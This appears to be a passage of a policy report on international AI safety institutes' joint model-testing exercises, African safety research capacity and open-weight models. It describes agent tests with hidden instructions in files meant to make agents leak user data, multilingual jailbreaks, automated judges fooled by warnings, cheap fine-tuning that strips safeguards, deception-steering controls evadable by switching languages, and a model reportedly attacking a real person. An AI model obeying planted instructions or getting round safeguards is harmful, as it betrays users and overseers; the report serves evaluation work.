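### What each member does

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) uses the public record of the network's three joint testing exercises to identify which institutes led, designed tasks and ran models. The first four columns below use the paper's counts. The last column covers access to models that were unreleased or restricted in 2026. Developers and governments arranged this access outside the network.

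| Member | Exercises it helped to lead | Exercises in which it ran models | People credited in the third exercise | Early or restricted access in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 12 | Not among the countries in Anthropic's June expansion |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 11 | Tested models before release, with an interruption in September |
| United States | 1 | 1 | None | Early access from American developers |
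| Japan | 1 | 1 | 3 | Some Japanese organisations had Mythos Preview |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | 14 | Some Australian organisations had Mythos Preview |
| France | 0 | 1 | 6 | Some French organisations had Mythos Preview |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | 7 | Some Korean organisations had Mythos Preview |
| EU AI Office | 0 | 1 | 4 | ENISA, a separate EU agency, had Mythos 5 by September |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 9 | Some Canadian organisations had Mythos Preview |
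| Kenya | 0 | 0 | 4 | Not among the countries in Anthropic's June expansion |
| India (not a member) | – | – | – | Fewer than ten organisations had Mythos Preview |

The number of people credited estimates how many worked on the exercise and is a poor guide to the size of the institute. Britain's institute has more than 100 technical staff. Australia's count may include people from outside research groups, since Australia drew on five of them for the second exercise, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

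The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya and Canada are the only members with no recorded model runs. Canada is rich, so national income cannot fully explain this. Adan and colleagues warn that the published accounts may describe the leaders' work more fully than other members' work, and that Canada or Kenya may have chosen to specialise in other tasks.

### One model and three scores

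In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They wanted to compare their testing methods, so they accepted that some of the benchmarks were probably too easy for the model.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the American institute measured a score of 96.4%, the British institute 94.8% and the Singaporean institute 89.9%. The three teams shared their code and logs, and traced the differences to how their software read the model's answers and the maximum answer length it allowed. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024).

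The second benchmark, SQuAD 2.0, tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text does not answer, to see whether the model makes up an answer. On a 100-point scale, the model scored 82.7 in the American test, 77.5 in the Singaporean and 73.3 in the British. The American team had told the model to reason step by step and had spent longer improving its instructions, but no team had made a mistake this time. If a law had required a score of 80, the model would have passed the American test and failed the other two.

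The American institute ran the third benchmark, which covers 14 languages, by itself. The model did best in English and far worse in Yoruba and Swahili, but the team had given it worked examples only in English, which may have lowered its scores in the other languages. There is no record that Kenya's institute helped to analyse the Swahili result.

### Two open models in ten languages

The network presented its second exercise in Paris in February 2025. Singapore and Japan led the main part, which used two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B. The institutes started with 699 English prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. They translated these into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu, producing more than 6,000 new prompts, although some languages got only part of the set.

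Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people who knew the language then checked its judgments. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on average, 85% of one model's answers and 74% of the other's were acceptable. Results in other languages were generally a little worse than in English, but within about 10 to 15 points of it. On privacy, however, English was as much as 14 points behind the best other language. Results were worst for jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of them acceptably.

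The automated judge was a bigger problem than these averages suggest. It disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15% in Telugu and more than 5% in four other languages. Japan's institute published a more detailed breakdown for 400 prompts, each put to both models. Its reviewers found 111 unacceptable answers, and the judge had accepted 59 of them. The judge never rejected an answer that the reviewers had accepted. Relying on it alone would have put the share of unacceptable answers at 6.5%, when the real figure was about 14%.

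Most often, the judge accepted an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. One prompt asked about running a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The model explained what the test would require and recommended getting legal advice. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human reviewer thought it encouraged the test.

The exercise's results came from a single run in each language, with few reviewers, and some translations were too literal. The reviewers could also see the automated judge's decisions, which may have influenced their own and made the judge look more accurate than it was.

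Britain led a smaller part of the exercise, on hacking, which tested Mistral Large on 40 challenges in English and Korean, with ten attempts at each, and on 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) gives lessons about method rather than scores. The main lesson was that agreeing on common software beforehand saved a lot of time, which fits the mismatched scores of the first exercise.

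### AI agents in nine languages

The third exercise, in July 2025, was the largest and tested AI agents. The United States is not among the nine listed participants, but the hacking part used a US government version of one benchmark.

Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It gave agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools such as email and file search. Some tasks were openly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the user asked for something innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's data elsewhere. The rest were innocent requests that a careless agent could mishandle, such as posting a list of tweets when one contained a password.

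*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the two agents as a larger closed model and a smaller open-weight one. The judges were another closed model and another open-weight model. The paper does not name any of the four. An ordinary API account would probably have been enough for the closed models, because the testers only needed to send tasks and read the responses.

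The closed model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the open-weight model 23%. Only the closed model did better in English than its average, and only slightly. These rates are far below those for conversation in the second exercise, which suggests that a model that gives safe answers may still act unsafely when it has tools. The comparison is rough, though, because the two exercises used different models and tasks.

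A low pass rate also does not always mean that an agent was dangerous. Agents also failed when they could not work out how to complete an innocent task, as happened in about 30% of such tasks in English. With 156 tasks and one run, the margin of error for a single language is about 8 percentage points, so small gaps between languages mean little.

The automated judges disagreed with people more often than before, on 23% and 28% of tasks on average, and most often in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. Agents' actions are harder to judge than short answers, but part of the increase may have come from a better method, because the organisers had moved the judges' decisions off the reviewers' main worksheet.

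Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran the hacking part, using two open models and 119 challenges. They ran ten attempts at each challenge, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and then changed one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark affected the success rate more than any of the settings did. The models solved almost no additional challenges when the token limit was doubled, whereas larger limits did help frontier models in the British institute's March 2026 tests.

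According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*, the agents ran into faults in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the challenges they failed, so their scores may understate what they could do. More randomness in the output made one of the two models perform worse, but the institute's summary and the full report differ on which one.

### What local testers notice

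Kenya's reviewers found problems that an English test would have missed. A model refused in Swahili to reveal a secret word but revealed it in the same answer. Another answer began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"), but the automated judge did not count it as a refusal. A user who asked what to do about a hacked online tax account got instructions for viewing past transactions. Some answers were entirely in English.

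The gap between the two models was also unusually large in Swahili, at up to 31 percentage points in some categories. That difference would matter to a Kenyan ministry choosing a model for a public service, but the ministry could not use the published result to choose between the two because Vij and colleagues did not reveal which model was which.

In the third exercise, Kenya wrote ten new tasks on phishing, impersonation and other fraud, about an eighth of all the fraud tasks. France was the only other member outside the leading institutes to contribute new tasks.

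Other members found errors in the tests themselves. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help someone violate the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Canada's reviewers, who were responsible for Cantonese and Farsi, pointed out that Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so helping was legal there. South Korea compared 127 cases in which an attack worked in either Korean or English but not both. It worked in Korean in 98 of them and in English in 29.

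The smaller institutes contributed local knowledge as well as language skills. A large country could hire speakers of all these languages, and the United States and Britain have plenty of them, but a translator in Washington might not know Canadian copyright law or how fraudsters in Nairobi approach their victims. Large institutes also don't always use the speakers they could find, as the Swahili test in the first exercise suggests.

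Singapore, a country of about six million people, helped to lead all three exercises and wrote the instructions that reviewers in the other countries followed. Its institute ran most of the language tests on Moonshot, a free testing toolkit. A country with a small population can evidently set the methods that others use if it has money and technical staff.

### Why Kenya ran no models

A shortage of computing power probably does not explain Kenya's role in the second exercise. If two models each answered 699 prompts with 500 tokens per answer, they would produce about 700,000 tokens in total. A rented server with eight GPUs could generate that many in an hour or two, and costs $20 an hour at the commercial price assumed earlier.

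The hacking tests in the third exercise needed more tokens. With 119 challenges, ten attempts at each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, they could have used up to 3 billion tokens per model. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, that would cost about $3,000, which a government could afford but a typical research credit would not cover. With the 100 million tokens per attempt that the British institute used in 2026, the same test could cost $119,000, and more for frontier models, which usually cost over $1 per million tokens. Money could therefore become the obstacle if the network starts testing frontier agents properly.

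Adan and colleagues argue that the main problem is who controls the exercises. Kenya had a larger part in designing the third exercise than the second, but Singapore still ran Kenya's tasks and decided how to score them. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models, lead at least one part of the exercise and be free to reuse the data afterwards. They also want organisers to check automated judges separately in each language.

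These conditions are sensible, but Kenya already has more freedom than the analysis suggests. Both models in the second exercise are open-weight, and Singapore put the prompts online. Kenya's institute could repeat the whole Swahili test, add its own prompts and publish the results with the models' names without asking anyone, though it would need a few technical staff with the time to do it. The argument about control is much stronger for closed models.

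### Which models, and when

All the models in the first two exercises were already public, so the results came too late to affect a release. In the second exercise, the network also told readers not to take the results as a sign of whether a model was safe or fit for release. This was reasonable for a study of methods, but it means the exercises could not serve as pre-release tests.

As of October 2026, the network's latest published joint exercise was the one from July 2025. Since then, developers had released several generations of more capable models. The British institute tested some of them before release, but the smaller members did not get to decide which models it tested or what it looked for.

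Britain could cheaply improve the network by including other members' tests in its own pre-release work. Kenya's ten fraud tasks and a few hundred Swahili prompts would add little to the cost of testing a frontier model. Kenya still could not choose the model, and the developer might limit what Britain could share, but testers could find a problem in Swahili before the release rather than months after it.

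Canada may get something closer to this through its separate AI security partnership with Britain, which it renewed on October 13, 2026. The two governments will share information about the risks and capabilities of frontier models, and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Kenya would gain more from such an exchange, because it has fewer other ways to get experience with frontier models.

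### India outside the network

India has an AI safety institute but does not belong to the network. No Indian institute took part in the third exercise, although it tested Hindi and Telugu, two of India's most widely spoken languages. These were among the languages in which the automated judges were least reliable.

Fewer than ten Indian organisations, some public and some private, got access to Mythos Preview, a restricted frontier model, according to the Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026). They were among about 150 more organisations, mostly in industries such as power, water and health care, that Anthropic invited to use the model in June 2026. Neither Anthropic nor the Indian organisations disclosed their names. The Indian government and the software industry's trade association had held meetings in the preceding weeks to ask for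 access.

The organisations received the model to look for security flaws in software. This work is valuable, since Anthropic's partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but it does not evaluate the model. A power company that uses Mythos Preview to check its own systems has no particular reason to find out whether the model deceives its users or gives dangerous answers in Hindi. The same applies to the organisations in Japan, Australia and the other member countries that joined the programme at that time.

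### Principles from San Diego and guidance from Seoul

At the San Diego meeting, the members discussed what makes a good evaluation. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement:

- Evaluators should decide what they want to find out before they start.
- They should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test.
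- They should choose settings that suit the purpose, which may be to find a model's best performance or its typical performance.
- They should check the quality of the work, for example by reading transcripts, even when resources are limited.
- They should report each evaluation separately.
- They should make the main findings clear to people who are not specialists.
- They should include estimates of uncertainty and make tests resemble real use.
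- They should consider different languages and cultures.

The joint exercises support most of this advice, and the last point draws heavily on the work of members that tested their own languages. The second and third exercises didn't follow some of the advice, since they relied on single runs for their language results. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, from the American standards agency NIST, announced the same agreement, so the United States was still taking part in the network's work after it missed the third exercise.

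The members did not settle whether every evaluation should start from a theory of how the model could cause harm, or how much evaluators should publish when the information could help someone misuse a model. They also left open how flexible report templates should be, how to test whole AI systems rather than just the models inside them, and what to prioritize when money, staff and time are short.

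In July 2026 the network's members met again in Seoul, alongside a major machine-learning conference, and completed their first guidance document. Several institutes also published their own answers to the open questions. Canada's answer favours as much openness as possible, but would withhold dangerous test data and details of successful jailbreaks. France's recommends starting with small tests and running larger ones only if the results could change a decision, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore's covers testing whole systems. The EU AI Office's safety unit also wrote one, according to *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department, ISED. Kenya is not among the authors listed in the ISED publication.

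The guidance covers only existing automated tests. It would help a new evaluator choose a benchmark, run it and find mistakes in the results. It also recommends checking automated scores against human judgements, which the Japanese results strongly support. It leaves out agents, attempts to break safeguards, and tests of how a model tends to behave, and these account for much of the work on frontier models. It also does not explain how to build a new test, which Kenya did for the third exercise. The members plan to write more guidance, especially on agents.

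The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has not settled whether a version of an evaluation that uses less compute counts as good practice. For institutes with little money, this is the most important question in the document. If such a version does not count, an institute could follow all the other recommendations and still fall short because of its budget.

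## African research groups and what open-weight models let them study

Outside government, a few African groups do AI safety research on very small budgets. AI Safety South Africa, a non-profit in Cape Town, has reported grants of $117,000 for running costs and $134,000 for research. The total of $251,000 is less than the $300,000 that Brundage and colleagues give as the lowest price of a basic frontier audit. No African group of this size can pay for deep access to a closed model, so any research on model internals has to use open-weight models.

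### The groups and their work

The ILINA Program, in Kenya, trains African graduates and publishes research on severe risks from AI. Its coordinator, Cecil Abungu, is a doctoral student at Cambridge, according to LawAI's *Cecil Abungu*. The programme's fellowship for early-career researchers has a governance track and a technical track.

ILINA's most substantial work on testing is *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, which it wrote with researchers at the University of Cape Town and elsewhere. Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026) argue that tests designed for rich countries can miss severe harm in places with weaker infrastructure. Their best example, which needs no computing power, is the threshold for catastrophic economic damage. Anthropic and OpenAI set it at hundreds of billions of dollars, more than Kenya's economy produces in a year, so an AI-assisted attack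 could ruin the country without reaching it. Ireri and colleagues would count a loss of 5% of a country's GDP as catastrophic, or around $6 billion for Kenya.

They also considered whether AI could become misaligned in a distinctively African way, and concluded that it could not. A model that learns to exploit a flaw in its training objective will do so in Lagos as well as in London. Unfamiliar languages and conditions are more likely to expose faults the model already has than to create new ones, which gives developers elsewhere a reason to care what testers in Nairobi find.

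AI Safety South Africa runs courses and research programmes. In 2025 it listed three operations staff and a strategic director, according to Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*. Its founder, Leo Hyams, led a four-person team that completed four paid tasks for Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute also awarded the $134,000 research grant for improving evaluation methods. One team member, Jaco Du Toit, has worked on cheap substitutes for tests of whether an AI agent could copy itself and survive on its own, according to AI Safety South Africa's *Community Update & Lightning Talks*. Reliable substitutes would help settle whether a low-budget evaluation can count as good practice, a question the international network left open.

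From January to April 2026 the group ran a fellowship in Cape Town on how AI agents cooperate. The fellowship accepted about one applicant in a hundred. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* describes the work of the ten fellows, who came from eight countries. One built a test of whether agents can identify when it is appropriate to share private information with other agents. Two others built a tool to test whether agents can faithfully represent people's views in a discussion.

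The University of Cape Town also hosts the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, which it launched in November 2025 with the Global Center on AI Governance. British and Canadian development agencies support the hub, according to AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025). The hub takes a broad view of safety, developing adversarial tests for AI systems trained in Africa and tools to detect disinformation in African languages, and studying AI-related violence against women. Masakhane, a research community that has worked on African languages since 2019, is better known than any of these groups. It mainly builds language technology, but safety testers could use its expertise.

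| Group | People | Documented funding | Documented compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILINA Program | Five co-authors of the 2026 paper | $12,000 stipends for junior fellows | None |
| AI Safety South Africa | Four leaders and organisers in 2025 | $251,000, plus separate grants for the fellowship | Donated GPU time for the fellowship |
| African Hub, Cape Town | Staff from several university departments | Part of a £58 million British and Canadian programme | A shared cluster, due by March 2027 |
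| AI Safety East Africa | Volunteers | None raised by late January 2026 | None |

The fellowship planned to spend $20,500 per fellow, with 46% going to the stipend and 2% to compute. That 2% is $410, enough for 164 GPU-hours at $2.50 each, or about a week on a single GPU. The fee for a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives grants on a smaller group's behalf, was four times as much. Lambda, an American cloud company, later donated the GPU time. Free compute would have saved the program less than the cost of one more fellow, so this group mainly lacks money for people.

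### Practical barriers

The most widely quoted figures on African GPU access come from a survey of data scientists on Zindi, an African platform that runs data-science competitions. Only 1% had GPUs on their own premises and 4% paid for cloud GPUs, according to an early-2025 essay from Brookings. The other 95% used free cloud tools with tight limits or laptops without GPUs. The essay doesn't give the survey's sample size or method. Zindi's users include students and hobbyists, so the figures are a poor guide to how many professional researchers lack a GPU.

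Another of the survey's numbers looks wrong. Most of the 4% who paid could afford $1,000 a month, which Brookings equates to two hours a day on an old Nvidia A100, or nearly $17 an hour. At $2.50 an hour, the same money would buy 13 hours a day. Perhaps the respondents were renting machines with several GPUs.

Only 51.5% of people in sub-Saharan Africa had electricity in 2022, and countries in the region average 87 blackouts a year, compared with one in North America. At that rate, a month-long job on a local server would stop about seven times. Saving progress every hour or so limits the lost work, but the server still needs batteries or a generator. A job on GPUs rented abroad keeps running during a local blackout, and the researcher can use a laptop on battery power until the electricity returns.

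**Bandwidth.** The 140 gigabytes of weights in a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 16 hours to download at 20 megabits a second. Renting also helps here, because the weights can go straight from the publisher to the rented machine and only text has to pass through the researcher's own connection.

**Distance from data centres.** South Africa is the only African country where the census of cloud companies found AI hardware. A Kenyan researcher's request to a server in Virginia takes a fraction of a second longer than one to a nearby server. That delay would make a voice assistant frustrating to use but makes no difference to an overnight evaluation. The server's location matters more for sensitive data, such as medical records that may not legally leave the country.

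**Foreign currency.** Cloud companies usually set their prices in dollars. The Nigerian naira lost about half of its value against the dollar in 2023, so the price of a GPU-hour in naira roughly doubled while salaries did not. A fiscal sponsor can partly solve this problem by holding a grant in dollars and paying suppliers directly. BERI is the sponsor for ILINA, according to Manifund's *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, and Ashgro is the sponsor for *AI Safety South Africa*. Such sponsorship does not help a lecturer who pays for experiments out of a local salary.

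AI Safety East Africa taught 40 people from six countries in 2025, and 22 finished the course. In late January 2026, its request for $5,000 had raised nothing with 29 days left, according to Kyalo's *AI Safety East Africa (AISEA)*. Donors had some reason to hesitate over a new volunteer group, and vetting one thoroughly could cost a funder more than the grant. This makes small requests easy to ignore even when they are good value.

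**Emigration and visas.** Brookings lists travel costs and strict visa rules among the reasons African researchers miss out on international networks. The Cape Town fellowship brought foreigners to Africa instead, and its organisers advertised the city as an option for researchers who struggle to get visas elsewhere. They also want to create safety jobs at African universities, but so far the successes they list include people who went on to BlueDot Impact and MATS, training organisations based in Britain and the United States. This helps those researchers but does not build a lasting team in Cape Town.

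A group can overcome all of these barriers and still fail to get access to a model. Sienka Dounia, a technical researcher at ILINA, told Brookings that his requests were met with scepticism. This is one person's experience, and developers also turn down applicants from rich countries, but a researcher from an unfamiliar institution has fewer ways to prove that a request is genuine.

### Computing power promised and delivered

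In March 2025 Cassava Technologies, founded by the Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa, announced an "AI factory" in Cape Town. TechCentral reported that Cassava planned to install 3,000 Nvidia GPUs in South Africa by June, then others in Egypt, Nigeria, Kenya and Morocco, at a total cost of up to $720 million.

In November Masiyiwa said that Cassava had bought 12,000 GPUs for the five sites and that the GPUs were already in Cape Town, according to ITWeb (2025). He also said Nvidia had told him that only 80 of its GPUs were available in Africa. That figure cannot include all Nvidia GPUs, since gaming computers contain them. About six months later, the Cape Town site had not yet gone live but was about to, and the head of Cassava's South African business called 12,000 to 13,000 GPUs across the continent an "aspiration", according to ITWeb.

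Some of the hardware exists. In June 2026 TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, placed Cassava's system 36th. The entry lists 285,696 cores but not the number of GPUs. A server of this type normally has eight H200 GPUs, each of which TOP500 counts as 132 cores, and two ordinary 48-core processors. That makes 1,152 cores per server, so the total matches exactly 248 servers, or 1,984 GPUs. Cassava had therefore delivered about two-thirds of the first 3,000 GPUs, a year late, unless it left some out of the test.

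| Offer | What was promised | Latest documented state |
|---|---|---|
| Cassava, South Africa | 3,000 GPUs by June 2025 | About 1,984 GPUs in June 2026 |
| Cassava, five countries | 12,000 GPUs | An "aspiration" in 2026 |
| Cassava and the Rockefeller Foundation | Compute for non-profits and other grantees in eight countries | Announced in November 2025 |
| African Compute Initiative | A university cluster within 12 months of March 2026 | Not yet due |
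| Stratos Lab and partners | More than 400 GPUs in South Africa | Announced in August 2026 |
| Finland | Help with access to the Lumi supercomputer | No agreement by November 1, 2026 |
| Lambda | GPU time for the Cape Town fellowship | Delivered |

Most of this capacity is for purposes other than safety research. The Rockefeller Foundation (2025) says the Rockefeller deal will supply organisations that advise farmers, care for mothers and teach children, and it names no safety group. *Local AI cloud project puts over 400 Nvidia GPUs to work* (Moyo, 2026) reports that the Stratos Lab machines are a commercial cloud service. *Finland Offers South African Researchers a Route to Lumi Supercomputer* (Whitehead, 2026) describes an offer to South African researchers generally.

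The African Compute Initiative is the most promising of the unfinished projects for safety researchers. The University of Cape Town's *Research & Innovation Focus* lists AI safety research as one of its purposes. The cluster should have about 100 users in its first year and 300 at five or more institutions by the end of its third, according to the university's *UCT to lead Africa's first higher education dedicated AI compute initiative* (2026). Researchers with unreliable internet will be able to submit a job, disconnect and collect the results later. The university also plans to install solar panels that generate 220 to 240 megawatt-hours a year. An eight-GPU server running constantly at 10 kilowatts uses about 88 megawatt-hours a year, so the panels could power two or three of them, not counting the power needed for cooling.

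Cassava could support 30 safety research projects with only one per cent of its Cape Town system's yearly capacity. That share is about 174,000 GPU-hours, enough for each project to use an eight-GPU server for a month. But Lambda's donation is the only offer in the table that has demonstrably reached African safety researchers so far. For a group of ten, cloud credit is quicker to arrange than a data centre and avoids the problem of blackouts.

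### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

A rented GPU is of little use without a good model to run on it, but open-weight models have improved quickly enough to make this a smaller problem. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, finds that two Chinese open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tests as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For open-weight models released from January to September 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months.

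The researchers first gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier. The researchers then ran each model ten times on the 32-step simulated attack that Mythos Preview was the first to complete. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier, and V4-Pro did worse. AISI considers the attack simulations weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has far fewer of them.

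The method measures how old the matching closed model is, but does not predict how long open-weight models will take to catch up with the best current one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had brought unusually large improvements in April, before GLM-5.2 came out, and Britain's AISI warns that open-weight models might not repeat them on the same schedule. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested a newer Chinese model, Kimi K3, on the same simulated attack. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

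The results also cover only hacking. An earlier AISI report, using outside data, put the gap in general performance at four to eight months. Neither figure measures how similar the models are in honesty or willingness to follow rules, which matter more to alignment researchers.

Many of these researchers can tolerate a lag of half a year, because a careful study often takes longer than that and a method for detecting deception in GLM-5.2 may well work on its successors. The lag is much more serious for someone who wants to warn the public about a new ability, since the closed model that introduced it has usually been on sale for months by then.

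### What researchers can study with the weights

One of ILINA's junior fellows is working on a project that would be impossible through an ordinary API. The fellow's web page, *Now* (2026), describes "runtime safety governors", which are meant to notice deception inside a model and correct it as the model writes. They use activation steering, a technique that usually works as follows:

1. The researcher runs the model on many pairs of prompts, one that leads to an honest answer and one that leads to a deceptive answer, and records the activations.
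2. The average difference between the two sets gives a direction, a pattern of numbers associated with deception.
3. While the model writes a new answer, a program measures how strongly that pattern is present and subtracts some of it when it is too strong.
4. The researcher checks whether the model has become more honest without becoming less useful.

The fellow is testing whether such controls still work in Swahili conversations. If a control developed in English fails in Swahili, anyone could get around it by switching languages, so the result would matter to every developer that uses the technique. A model with 8 billion parameters is enough for a first study.

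| Question | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|
| What happens inside a model when it deceives someone? | Yes |
| How much harmful training does it take to remove a model's safeguards? | Yes |
| Why does a model refuse a request in English and accept it in Swahili? | Yes, and the researcher can also try to fix the fault |
| Is a developer's next closed model too dangerous to release? | No, because outsiders do not have it |
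| Do a company's filters and account monitoring stop attackers? | No, because they run on the company's servers |
| Why did Mythos 5 attack a real person? | No, because a different model had different training |

Open weights also make results easier to check, because teams in Cape Town and Lima can run the same downloaded file years apart and compare results.

Whether the most capable systems are safe to use depends on the answers to the questions in the lower half of the table. An African group could discover how deception works in an open-weight model and still be unable to find out whether Anthropic or OpenAI had dealt with it in their own models.

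### The cost of running the largest models

Testing a model's behaviour costs little when another company hosts the model. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 a run with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A $1,000 research credit would cover 11 runs with Opus, while $1,000 in cash would buy about 840 with V4-Pro. Rare behaviour shows up only in large samples, so a small group can afford to study it in V4-Pro but not in Opus.

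Ireri and colleagues overstate the cost of testing closed models. They estimate that a project using 50 million output tokens a month could cost $6,000 a month at $10 per million, but it would cost $500 a month, or $6,000 a year. Tests of agents can use far more tokens, but many studies of language and refusals need fewer.

Studying a model's internals is harder because the researcher needs the whole model in GPU memory. Ireri and colleagues estimate that second-hand hardware costs $4,500 to $9,000 for a 70-billion-parameter model and $40,000 to $300,000 or more for the largest models. The cheaper setup costs as much as renting one GPU for roughly 75 to 150 days, so buying makes sense for a group that will use it all year and has reliable power.

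Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Forkast (2026). Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, its weights would take 1.4 terabytes, more than twice the memory of a server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs. Three such servers would hold the weights and leave some room for the calculations. Renting them at $2.50 per GPU-hour would cost $60 an hour, or $43,200 for 30 days, more than two Cape Town fellowships. The newer B300 servers that Stratos Lab is installing in South Africa have about two terabytes of memory each, so one should be enough for a compressed copy.

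Compression can change a model's behaviour slightly, so someone who finds a fault in a compressed copy has to check that the original has it too. Ireri and colleagues suggest saving money by using small models for routine work and large ones only for difficult cases. This works well for scoring answers, but not for studying behaviour that appears only in large models.

### Reliance on Chinese developers

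GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3 all come from Chinese companies. In its evaluation of an earlier Kimi model, CAISI observed that a growing number of Chinese developers were working at the open-weight frontier. African researchers who use these models to avoid depending on American companies for access therefore rely on Chinese companies for new models.

This kind of dependence is easier to live with. When the US government cut off foreign users of Fable 5 in June 2026, they lost access within hours. The Chinese government could not take back a copy of GLM-5.2 from a server in Nairobi, but it could tell companies to stop publishing new weights. The companies could also decide to keep their best models for paying customers. Western developers have already made similar choices, and Brookings cites OpenAI and the French company Mistral as examples of retreats from openness. If new releases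 stopped, researchers would keep their old models, but these would become less relevant each year.

The weights also come without full training records, so a researcher in Accra who finds that GLM-5.2 deceives users may still need Z.ai's help to learn why.

### Whether restricting open weights would improve safety

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Vinicius Santana Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open-weight models could make AI less safe. Most countries cannot train a frontier model, so open weights are one of their few ways to build AI systems that they control. If governments block that route without offering another, Gomes expects people to turn to unofficial copies, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services, where regulators are less likely to see what they do.

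Gomes' evidence for this shift is indirect. It includes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia GPUs and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that their staff were using banned AI tools. Both show that people evade restrictions, but neither concerns model weights or shows that evasion does more harm than unrestricted release would have. The argument is stronger for research, because safety researchers mostly obey the rules, so a ban would stop the ILINA fellow's project but might only inconvenience a criminal.

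The main objection to open-weight models is that they can be misused. Anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. The safeguards may be weak to begin with. SaferAI, a non-profit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks in its tests, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The British and American institutes judged that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in.

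Gomes replies that closed models have the same weakness, so restricting downloads would not remove it. In one study, training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's own service undermined its safeguards for less than $0.20. This is a good reason not to treat closed models as safe, but open-weight models are still riskier. OpenAI can inspect the examples a customer uploads, close the account and repair the service for everyone, whereas nobody can do any of this once a model has been downloaded.

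Misuse is also a danger to Africa. AISI describes the 4-to-7-month gap as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. This helps only defenders with access to those models. Kenya was not among the countries in Anthropic's June expansion of Mythos Preview, so a Kenyan hospital could face attacks from an open-weight model without the same chance to prepare.

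Gomes would keep the weights open and put the controls in the hardware. Chips would record or verify what people run on them, and unverified jobs above a certain size would be blocked. An international body, loosely modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would oversee the system. Gomes acknowledges that older chips lack these features and that the records could threaten civil liberties. Safety research poses a further difficulty, because a researcher who removes a model's safeguards to study them runs much the same job as a criminal who wants to use the result. The hardware could not be used to distinguish the two, so someone would again have to decide which researchers to trust. Removing safeguards also takes very little computing power, so these jobs could fall below the size limit.

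A narrower restriction would hinder African researchers much less than a general ban. Most of the projects described here could use models with 70 billion parameters or fewer, which are well behind the frontier in dangerous abilities. Governments could leave these models unrestricted and ask developers to withhold a model's weights only if tests show that it would give attackers substantial new help. Researchers would then need another way to study the internals of the restricted models, such as running their analysis tools on the developer's servers, because otherwise the fewest outsiders would be able to examine the most dangerous models.

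## Whether testing by a few countries can be legitimate oversight

A few governments test the most capable AI models, sometimes before release, and people in other countries have to decide how far to rely on the results. An institution is legitimate if people have good reason to accept its judgements even when they disagree with them. If British testing is legitimate, a Kenyan minister can treat a British finding much like one from Kenya's own experts, rather than as just a foreign government's opinion.

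### Three grounds of legitimacy

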